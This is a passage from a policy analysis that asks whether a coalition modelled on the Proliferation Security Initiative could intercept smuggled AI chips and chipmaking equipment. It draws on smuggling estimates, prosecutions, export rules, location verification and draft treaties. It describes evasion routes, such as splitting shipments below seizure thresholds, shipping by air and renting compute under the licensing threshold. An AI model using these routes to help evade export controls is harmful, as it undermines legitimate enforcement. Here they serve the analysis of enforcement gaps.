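Traffickers may also switch methods. Valencia mentions a study of insurance records which concluded that North Korean ships were probably not smuggling materials for weapons of mass destruction, because other countries watched them too closely. But North Korea could use aircraft and foreign ships instead, so the surveillance may have deterred smuggling on North Korean ships without reducing the trade much.

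### A qualified success?

Some praise for the PSI went well beyond the evidence. A 2009 bill in the US House of Representatives, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, declared that the PSI had "repeatedly demonstrated its effectiveness", although no agency had yet worked out how to measure its effectiveness.

Durkalec is more careful, calling the PSI a "qualified success" and admitting that nobody can objectively assess how well it stops shipments. He points mainly to how it has prepared states to act. Exercises and meetings have made officials more confident about their legal powers and about whom to call abroad, and participants have reviewed their national laws. He also credits PSI states with helping to bring about the treaties that make it a crime to carry weapons of mass destruction by sea and air, and he found no reports that PSI operations had broken international law.

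These benefits are plausible. Phil Goff, then a New Zealand minister, told the Operational Experts Group in 2007 that a PSI state was now much more likely to find out that a ship carrying weapons parts was heading its way, though he had reason to speak well of the PSI at one of its own meetings. GAO records a smaller but more concrete example from 2011, when the Colombian police asked the FBI for PSI training that the FBI could not afford to provide. The FBI used its PSI contacts to introduce them to Spanish officials who had already scheduled a suitable course for Latin American countries.

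Durkalec had serious reservations, though. He found that the 21 states in the expert group had gained the most from the training, that the rest had no long-term programme, and that participants had never set clear objectives for judging the initiative. He warned that it could gradually fade away.

Valencia is more sceptical, but the two disagree less than their tone suggests. He accepts that the focus on interdiction has probably constrained some of the trade, or at least made traffickers change their tactics. He mainly objects that states can build these weapons from dual-use parts, and cites William Perry, a former US defence secretary, who called controlling such technology a "hopeless task". Valencia thinks a significant share of shipments might get through even with near-universal support.

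Some of his evidence has the same flaw as the official totals. The International Atomic Energy Agency received 243 reports of missing or illegally trafficked nuclear material in the year to June 2008, which he takes as a sign that the traffic remained heavy despite the PSI. But more reports could also mean that governments were looking harder. The argument about dual-use parts is much stronger, and the components in North Korea's rockets support it.

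The PSI is cheap. The Defense Department, the only American agency that consistently reported its PSI spending, put its costs at about $519,000 in its 2011 report, not counting salaries or ship fuel. If the contacts and training helped stop even one important cargo every few years, they were probably worth the money. Stopping an occasional cargo is much easier than keeping a determined government from getting a weapon, and the PSI could do it even if most shipments still arrived.

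Valencia wants a neutral body, preferably within the UN, to assess the intelligence and coordinate interdictions. Governments would be reluctant to give up that much control, but they could keep better records without doing so. Each could log the requests it sends and receives, how long each answer took, and whether a search followed and found anything. The expert group could publish yearly totals without naming a ship or a source. The totals would not show what would have happened without the PSI, but if flag states began answering in two hours instead of two days, its supporters would have better evidence than a count of seizures.

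## AI chips and chipmaking equipment as cargo to intercept

AI chips are easier to smuggle than most of the goods the PSI's founders had in mind, but the largest chipmaking machines are much harder.

### A valuable cargo that travels by air

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual yardstick for AI chips. Buyers normally get it in a server that holds eight chips and weighs about 130 kilograms, or 170 in its packaging. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. That is $50,000 a chip, $400,000 a server, and about $2,400 per kilogram of packaged freight.

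The North Korean arms that Thailand seized from a plane in Bangkok in 2009 were worth about $500 per kilogram. The same weight of packaged servers, 35 tons, would have held about 1,600 chips worth roughly $80 million.

Air freight adds little to the price of goods this valuable, so a smuggler can avoid the sea. Boarding agreements and naval patrols don't help in that case, and officials have to find the cargo at an airport or a land border.

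An AI server looks much like any other server, and cargo scanners at ports do not reliably distinguish the two. An officer who opens the case can identify a chip more easily than carbon fibre, because the chip normally carries a model name and a serial number. But the chip is legal in most countries, so the officer still needs to know who will use it and where.

The lawful trade in AI chips is also far larger than the lawful trade in centrifuge rotors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s.

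Few companies design advanced AI chips, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of them, but the chips can still be hard to follow because the designers often do not sell to the final user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Because the factories are outside the United States, American investigators also find it harder to notice a diversion or step in.

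### Two training runs as freight

The size of an AI training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. An H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days therefore needs:

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 320 chips

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs a hundred times as many. For comparison, outside estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

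| | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips, for 90 days | 320 | 32,000 |
| Eight-chip servers | 40 | 4,000 |
| Packaged weight | About 7 tonnes | About 680 tonnes |
| Freight | One or two shipping containers, or a small part of a cargo plane | 100 containers or more, or seven flights carrying 100 tonnes each |
| Price, at $50,000 a chip | $16 million | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity for the servers | 0.4 megawatts | 40 megawatts |

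These figures leave out cables, switches and cooling equipment. They are also based on the H100, which is no longer the best chip available. Epoch AI's conversion figures imply that one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so 16 eight-chip servers would be enough for the smaller run.

The smaller shipment would be very hard to find without a tip. It is about the size of a normal order on the Chinese black market. One vendor there told The New York Times that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. The buyer could also split the shipment into single servers, each of which would fit in a van.

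The larger project is much more exposed and is likely to attract attention at some point, though perhaps not before the chips arrive. It needs a billion-dollar budget, several suppliers or one very large one, and a building with the power supply of a small town. Even the order for 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, according to the broker who arranged it. But Epoch AI counts those chips as diverted, and American prosecutors have described a scheme more than twice the size of the larger project.

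Stopping part of the cargo does the buyer limited damage. As in the earlier carbon-fibre example, officials could catch a consignment or two while nearly all of the cargo arrived. A centrifuge plant may have to wait for a missing part, but a training run can go ahead on fewer chips and take longer. A run that takes 90 days on 40 servers would take 100 days on 36.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

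CNAS estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the second, a front company sets up as a cloud provider, buys large numbers of chips from server builders or chip companies, and re-exports some of them.

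The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, a range of plausible values, based on reported cases where they could. They then had a computer draw values from these ranges many times and used the spread of the results as their estimate, which put smuggled chips at 1% to 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025, giving a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s). The median is 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. This estimate combines one calculation based on alleged diversions outside China, with a median of about 530,000, and another based on sellers inside China, with a median of about 700,000.

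The two results are fairly close, but the second calculation borrows part of CNAS's model, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The first calculation depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling becomes public. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The real total is about 375,000 if that is 80% of it, and 3 million if it is only 10%. Both figures assume that every allegation is true, while Epoch AI allows for some being false. Epoch AI's middle guess of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no closer comparison was available.

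According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, though trading partners' figures often differ for legitimate reasons.

In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) identified 50 individual shipments that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one H100 server in the smuggler's order. She also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. These are probably part of a much larger trade, and they show how small a single consignment can be.

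AI chips also go to countries other than China. Bloomberg reported that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million had reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

### Prosecutors arrive after the chips

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over AI servers. Prosecutors later put the transactions at $390 million. Epoch AI lists two cases that total the same amount and involve about 15,600 H100s.

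In the United States, a company called Hao Global made a plea deal over 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. The Justice Department said in December 2025 that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in the same investigation.

The largest case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. By April 2026, prosecutors had accused several of its employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the whole scheme involved about 80,000 chips but warns that courts have not yet tested most of the allegations it counts. The US government had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before it announced the charges.

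Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The missing 50,000 are not necessarily in China, but they alone would be enough for the larger training run.

In most of these cases, investigators reconstructed trades that had already happened. Epoch AI observes that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender once also reveals the earlier deals. This helps break up a network but does not bring the chips back. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American officials had secretly put location trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. Such trackers could warn officials while the goods are still moving, which is what an interdiction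 most requires.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has little money for this work. It had about $55 million a year for enforcement when CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

### Machines too big to hide

Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes, costs well over $100 million and fills around 40 freight containers. ASML's engineers spend months installing it.

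Customs officers should rarely need to intercept an EUV machine, because ASML knows every customer and the Dutch government can stop a sale by refusing a licence. A front company could not quietly buy one and resell it in an electronics market. If a machine did leave without permission, a single seizure can end a project, because the buyer could not replace it, as in the earlier calculation.

The maker of an EUV machine also keeps some control after delivery, because the machine needs spare parts, software and regular visits from specialists, and its output falls without them. An AI chip can run for years without any help from Nvidia.

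Much of the other equipment in a chip factory is easier to move than an EUV machine. A factory needs hundreds of tools for etching, coating and inspecting silicon, most of them from American, Japanese or Dutch companies. Older tools are sold second-hand, including the deep ultraviolet lithography machines that preceded EUV, and China has already bought many of those machines lawfully. Spare parts may fit in a parcel. Interdiction would be more useful against this equipment than against EUV machines, but officials would again be looking for ordinary-looking industrial components, like the valves and pressure gauges that Iran bought.

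The restrictions on equipment matter because they limit how many chips China can make itself. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that the restrictions make it more expensive for China to produce chips on the scale the largest AI models need.

### What the export rules allow

A customs officer can treat a chip as contraband only if a rule prohibits the sale, and the American rules have changed repeatedly. The United States restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits. It lifted that restriction in July.

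In January 2026 the Commerce Department went further and eased limits on sales to China of the H200, a more capable version of the H100. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

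Chips that reach China from a third country still face a presumption of refusal. An H200 shipped to China from Malaysia therefore probably has no licence, while one shipped from the United States may have one. A customs officer can use the route to help judge whether a shipment is licensed, provided the paperwork shows the true route.

Approved sales may have overtaken smuggling. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a House committee's finding that the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025, although the figures use different units and approved chips may never ship. Crawford also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.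 Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that the H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without weakening China's drive to make its own chips.

It would be awkward for Washington to ask Malaysia to seize a crate of H200s while approving hundreds of thousands for the same destination. Washington's best defence is that a licence sets conditions on the customer, which a smuggler avoids. That legal distinction is reasonable, but relying on it makes the security argument harder to make to a government that loses money by helping.

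The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Of the five countries, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have endorsed the PSI.

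American allies have their own export rules, mostly for equipment. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, and in 2023 it began to require licences for the more advanced of the older lithography machines. Japan began to require licences for exporting 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. In July 2025 Malaysia, which is not a formal ally, began to require a permit for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. This rule is especially relevant to interdiction because it gives Malaysian officers a domestic law to apply to cargo that is only passing through.

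### Asking the chip where it is

BIS has no reliable way to track a chip after its first export. Location verification is meant to fix this by letting the owner periodically prove that the chip is still where it should be.

The most promising method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip, the chip sends back a coded reply that no other chip can produce, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is at most:

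*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2

If the server is in Singapore and the chip replies in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow reply proves much less. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be 4,000 kilometres away or nearby on a bad connection.

Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET compared five kinds of methods for checking where chips are, including video inspections and satellite positioning. They found that only physical inspections and these signal checks were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable. They also simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal checks did. Feldgoise still sees serious limits to signal checks and would keep inspections as a supplement. *Location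 Verification for AI Chips*, from the research institute IAPS, argues that companies could add the checks cheaply through software alone.

Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection holds for rented computing, but it is a weak argument against checking for chips that have physically moved.

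A more basic problem for interdiction is that a chip in a crate has no power and cannot respond to a signal. The check would reveal a diversion only after the chip was running somewhere else or had failed to report. By then the first consignment would already have arrived, though investigators could still trace the seller and stop the next one.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us. The Senate's annual defence bill would include it and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, according to a July report posted by Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Congress was still negotiating in mid-November, with a final text due in December, so the act was not yet law at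 the start of that month.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that one of these is "periodic" inspection, which could be announced in advance. Owners could then move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent the same problem.

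The industry's main objection is technical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account is believable because Nvidia already sells large customers a tool that monitors their chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in.

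A second bill would reward people who report chip smuggling. It passed the Senate on 20 May 2026 but had not passed the House, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill may help interdiction more than tracking would, because an informant inside a trading company can give a warning before the goods leave.

### What never crosses a border

A company that cannot import chips can rent them abroad and use them over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the American law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not legally have bought.

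The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of chip capacity. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many chips could complete a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The smaller project in the example could therefore rent all 320 of its chips without triggering the rule, while the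 larger one would need about 42 times the threshold. Enforcement depends on data centres knowing their customers, since remote rental involves no cargo for customs officers to stop.

Interdiction also cannot stop chips that have already been delivered. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, the country has about two million. In principle that is enough for about 60 of the larger runs at once, although they belong to many owners who are using them for other things. A new project could buy or borrow chips inside the country. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, according to Epoch AI, so police there have no reason to interfere.

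China also makes its own chips. CNAS could identify the hardware used for 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable. But a developer who cannot get Western chips can use domestic ones at a higher cost. Every seizure makes domestic chips more attractive, and only the controls on chipmaking equipment do much to limit their use.

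Not every dangerous project needs a large shipment. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and useful smaller models have already weakened the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. If a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can eventually achieve what once took 10²⁶, the chips required would fill a container or two instead of seven planes.

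A project that copies a finished model can skip the training run. A model with a trillion weights, the numbers it learned in training, takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte. That fits on a portable drive, or can be sent over a one-gigabit internet connection in a little over two hours. Whoever receives the copy still needs chips to run it, but far fewer than it took to train. The United States included a control on some model weights in its January 2025 export rules but never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

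## A chip interdiction coalition built on the same model

A coalition to intercept AI chips would first have to agree on what it was trying to stop, because no international rule prohibits any AI project or makes AI chips contraband. The PSI could rely on treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and later on UN sanctions. A customs officer in Singapore who finds a crate of H200s bound for Hong Kong has no comparable rule to apply. The United States may object to the shipment, but its export controls are American law.

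### Three proposals for a rule

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its researchers think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the smaller project in the freight example, which needed 320 H100s for 90 days. The limit is low, since by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this limit.

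Nobody can tell from a shipment of chips how many FLOP they will perform, so the draft also controls the chips. Parties would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. They would also have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and get approval from a technical body, which would presumptively approve transfers between parties and deny transfers to anyone else. If there is credible evidence of a prohibited project, Article XII lets parties take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, military strikes and "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters".

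Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to guard AI chips as they guard enriched uranium. They worry mainly about "rogue actors" such as terrorists, and urge China to secure its own chips too. Between great powers, they rely more on deterrence, which would escalate from spying to attacks on data centres. The uranium comparison has limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites earlier work noting that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that hardware controls may achieve less once somebody releases a trained model.

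The third proposal is the Secure Chips Agreement, which Haydn Belfield sets out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). An international agency would set safety and security standards, and members would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met them. The agreement could start with a few members, because the key suppliers are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the threat of losing access to be powerful, since chips become outdated too quickly for a country to stockpile them for long. He describes smuggling as relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, which suggests that the agreement would need some way to intercept them.

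Most proposals contain little about the journey between factory and data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposed agreements into categories. Three proposals include export controls on AI chips and two include ways to detect illegal trade in them, but no category covers stopping a shipment in transit. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking every chip from the factory onwards would be technically sufficient, though they set aside legal and commercial obstacles. They also accept that acquiring chips in transit is easier for projects that need fewer of them.

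A small project may be easiest to catch while its chips are in transit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The servers for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would draw only 0.4 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 10,000 chips would probably be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

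None of the three proposals appears to cite the PSI. Hendrycks and his co-authors look to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports. Belfield lists several other export-control groups. MIRI's draft allows interdiction, but its precedents for Protective Actions are sanctions, sabotage and air strikes, not cargo seizures. The comparison that follows is therefore original, and the AI literature offers no worked-out version to check it against.

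### What would count as contraband

The PSI's participants decide case by case which countries and groups are "of proliferation concern". This works fairly well because few governments want North Korea to have nuclear weapons. Governments agree far less about AI, so a chip coalition that copied this vague definition would probably spend its time arguing about whom to target.

A FLOP limit is more precise, but an officer at an airport couldn't apply it, because the same 320 chips might be going to run a chatbot or to train a prohibited model. MIRI's rule on transfers is more useful because the officer would only have to check whether the shipment had approval. The people who approved it would be responsible for judging the buyer's intentions. Parties would need to write this rule into national law. Officers could still miss AI servers that a smuggler had labelled as ordinary ones, so the coalition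 would still depend on tips.

The draft's seizure clause covers only clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so a smuggler could avoid it by sending 320 H100s as 20 consignments of 16, each made up of two eight-chip servers. The rule on transfers has no minimum size, so it is the better basis for seizing cargo.

Smaller shipments of chips would also become worth stopping over time. MIRI's researchers cite a historical trend of the computation needed for a given level of ability falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 320 chips today would take about 12 in three years, fewer than the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring. MIRI proposes restricting AI research as well, but customs officers cannot enforce that.

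### Contact points, ports and airports

The PSI's network of named officials could carry over with little change, but they would have to work faster. American officials had less than two days to stop the BBC China, but a cargo jet flies the 2,600 kilometres from Singapore to Hong Kong in about three hours, so a request to stop a shipment has to arrive before take-off. The network should also include the chip companies. The shipowner was the most useful private contact in the BBC China case, but for AI chips it might be Nvidia or a server maker, which may be able to match a serial number to a customer.

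The PSI's powers in ports and airports carry over best to chips. Most of the six actions in its Statement would still make sense if they referred to AI chips and chipmaking equipment shipped without approval, but they would work only in countries with a law against such shipments. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* describes a Florida case in which four people used a sham company to smuggle 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Both countries have endorsed the PSI, but its principles cover weapons of mass destruction, so endorsing it gave their officers no reason to stop the chips.

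Other hubs would need a law like Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025. Until they have one, their officers can use the "broken tail-light" method, because smugglers often lie about what is in the crate and a false customs declaration is an offence almost everywhere.

Much of the PSI's law and diplomacy concerns flag-state consent, which would be nearly useless for interdicting cargo that travels by air. The eleven American boarding agreements concern weapons materials, so the United States would have to renegotiate them to cover chips. Renegotiation might be worthwhile for second-hand chipmaking machines, which are heavy enough to go by sea.

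### Exercises, money and staff

A chip coalition could run more informative exercises than the PSI does, and without warships. AI servers are ordinary commercial goods, so officials could send some through a hub under false papers and see whether customs caught them. Only a few senior people in the host country would need to know. If customs stopped 10 of 50 test crates, the estimated catch rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. That range is wide, but the PSI has never had even a rough figure like this. Scher and colleagues suggest sting operations against smugglers, mainly within a country's own borders, and these could use similar methods.

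Paying port states should be easier than it is under the PSI, because seized chips are valuable. Forty servers cost $16 million at the smuggler's price used earlier. If the port state sold them to a licensed buyer for half that, the $8 million should easily cover the search, storage and lawyers. But officials might start seizing cargo for the income, so a court should have to confirm each seizure. Some of the proceeds could also go into a fund to compensate owners whose goods officials held by mistake.

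Under MIRI's draft, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay for the coalition's general budget. This limits free-riding because the costs fall on the two countries likely to care most.

Unlike the PSI, which has no organisation of its own, a coalition that defines contraband as chips without approval needs at least a small permanent staff. The staff would record approved transfers, answer customs officers at night and protect companies' sales data. More than a hundred governments could not do this by email, and most would not want the United States to do it for them. The coalition would also lose some of the informality that let the PSI's founders agree on a text in three months.

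### The states that would have to act

Besides the United States and China, seven governments matter most for this trade, and six of them have endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative. The membership list in *Singapore hosts Proliferation Security Initiative Operational Experts Group Meeting*, from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, includes four of them.

| State | What it controls | PSI status | If China is the target | If China and the US lead |
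|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Production of most advanced chips | Outside | Stop diversion while under Chinese military pressure | Follow the rules by declaration and accept inspections |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Founder; expert group | Keep refusing licences and watch spare parts | Accept a US and Chinese veto over equipment sales |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment | Founder; expert group | As for the Netherlands | As for the Netherlands |
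| South Korea | Most of the specialised memory in AI chips | Endorsed in 2009; expert group | Control memory sales to a major customer | Report memory production and sales |
| Singapore | A trading and transshipment hub | Expert group | Inspect cargo going to a major trading partner | Inspect cargo going to non-parties |
| Malaysia | A hub with many data centres | Endorsed in 2014 | Enforce its permit rule against shipments to China | Enforce it against shipments to non-parties |
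| UAE | Dubai's re-export trade; a large buyer of chips | Endorsed | Stop re-exports and account for its own chips | Accept monitoring or lose access |

Officials from these states already know one another from PSI exercises, which would help. But none of the states agreed to stop shipments of computer chips when it endorsed the PSI, and the government with the most control over chip supply is not part of the PSI.

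### If China is the target

A coalition against Chinese AI projects would be the quicker of the two to set up, because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan already restrict exports to China. But China would veto any Security Council mandate for it. The UN has required states to inspect cargo going to North Korea, whereas governments in this coalition would have to act under their own laws and be willing to offend Beijing.

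Officials would have to catch every shipment before its last flight to China, because police there, including in Hong Kong, would have no reason to help. If the Chinese government wanted a cargo badly enough, it could send a state aircraft, which foreign officials cannot search.

China also already has about two million H100-equivalents, and a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 320, or 0.016% of them. Interdiction could slow the growth of the largest Chinese projects, which need tens of thousands of new chips, but it could not enforce MIRI's limit inside China.

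A post by eva b on LessWrong, an online forum, proposes how a small coalition could pressure countries outside it. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, refuse AI services from non-members, and then escalate through sanctions and embargoes to full economic isolation. This might work against a small country, but using the later steps against China would badly damage the members' own economies, so Beijing would have good reason to doubt that the coalition would go that far.

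### If China and the United States lead together

MIRI's researchers argue that neither the United States nor China can solve the problem alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before another country did. This version of the coalition would aim its interdictions at such third countries.

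A coalition that included China would have a much better chance of working. Chinese police would have a reason to shut down the market where most known smuggled chips now end up, and Chinese-made chips would come under the same controls as Nvidia's. A country with no chip industry would have to import all the chips it needed. But an agreement between governments would not be enough. China voted for the UN sanctions on North Korea, yet traders in Beijing still sold parts that ended up in North Korean rockets.

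China's support would remove one potential veto in the Security Council, but Russia, Britain or France could still block a resolution. Russia is the most likely to object, since it has reportedly obtained thousands of restricted chips through India. Without a resolution, the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so if India did not join, its officials would have no duty to inspect shipments to Russia.

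Taiwan might be easier to include in this coalition than in one against China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Beijing would have to tolerate it, which seems more likely if Beijing is helping to run the coalition.

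Other members may dislike how much power the two leaders would have. Under the draft, even a sale of chipmaking equipment between two parties would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so China could stop a Dutch company from supplying a Japanese factory. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of 15, with seats for the Security Council's five permanent members and majority votes on most matters. The later draft gives both the United States and China a veto, which makes them more likely to join but makes the treaty less attractive to almost every other country.

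The veto also weakens the check on wrongful seizures. A party may take a Protective Action first, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, but Malaysia could not.

Neither government has agreed to anything like this. MIRI's researchers themselves write that the political will does not exist yet.

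### Is it security or trade policy?

China could reasonably say that a chip interdiction coalition was protecting American companies. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a two-track US policy of tightening access to advanced chips while selling other countries complete packages of American AI technology. Chatham House criticises American policy for treating chips as a geopolitical prize, to be withheld or bargained with. Washington's decision to license H200 sales to China makes it even harder to believe that the coalition's purpose is security.

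Belfield replies that a Secure Chips Agreement would be fairer than the present controls, because China could get chips by meeting the standards. But Chinese companies can now get licences for H200s without Beijing accepting any limits on its AI projects, so Beijing would have less reason to accept limits in exchange for chips than when he made the proposal.

The best answer to the charge would be a limit that also bound the countries enforcing it. MIRI's draft would do this by requiring American companies to stop training above 10²⁴ FLOP too. A coalition that intercepted China's chips while letting its own members train models of any size would have no good answer. Even a shared limit would not resolve the complaint about hierarchy. Belfield expects that the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, could resent conditions that others had written, much as some countries resent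 the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

### Retaliation

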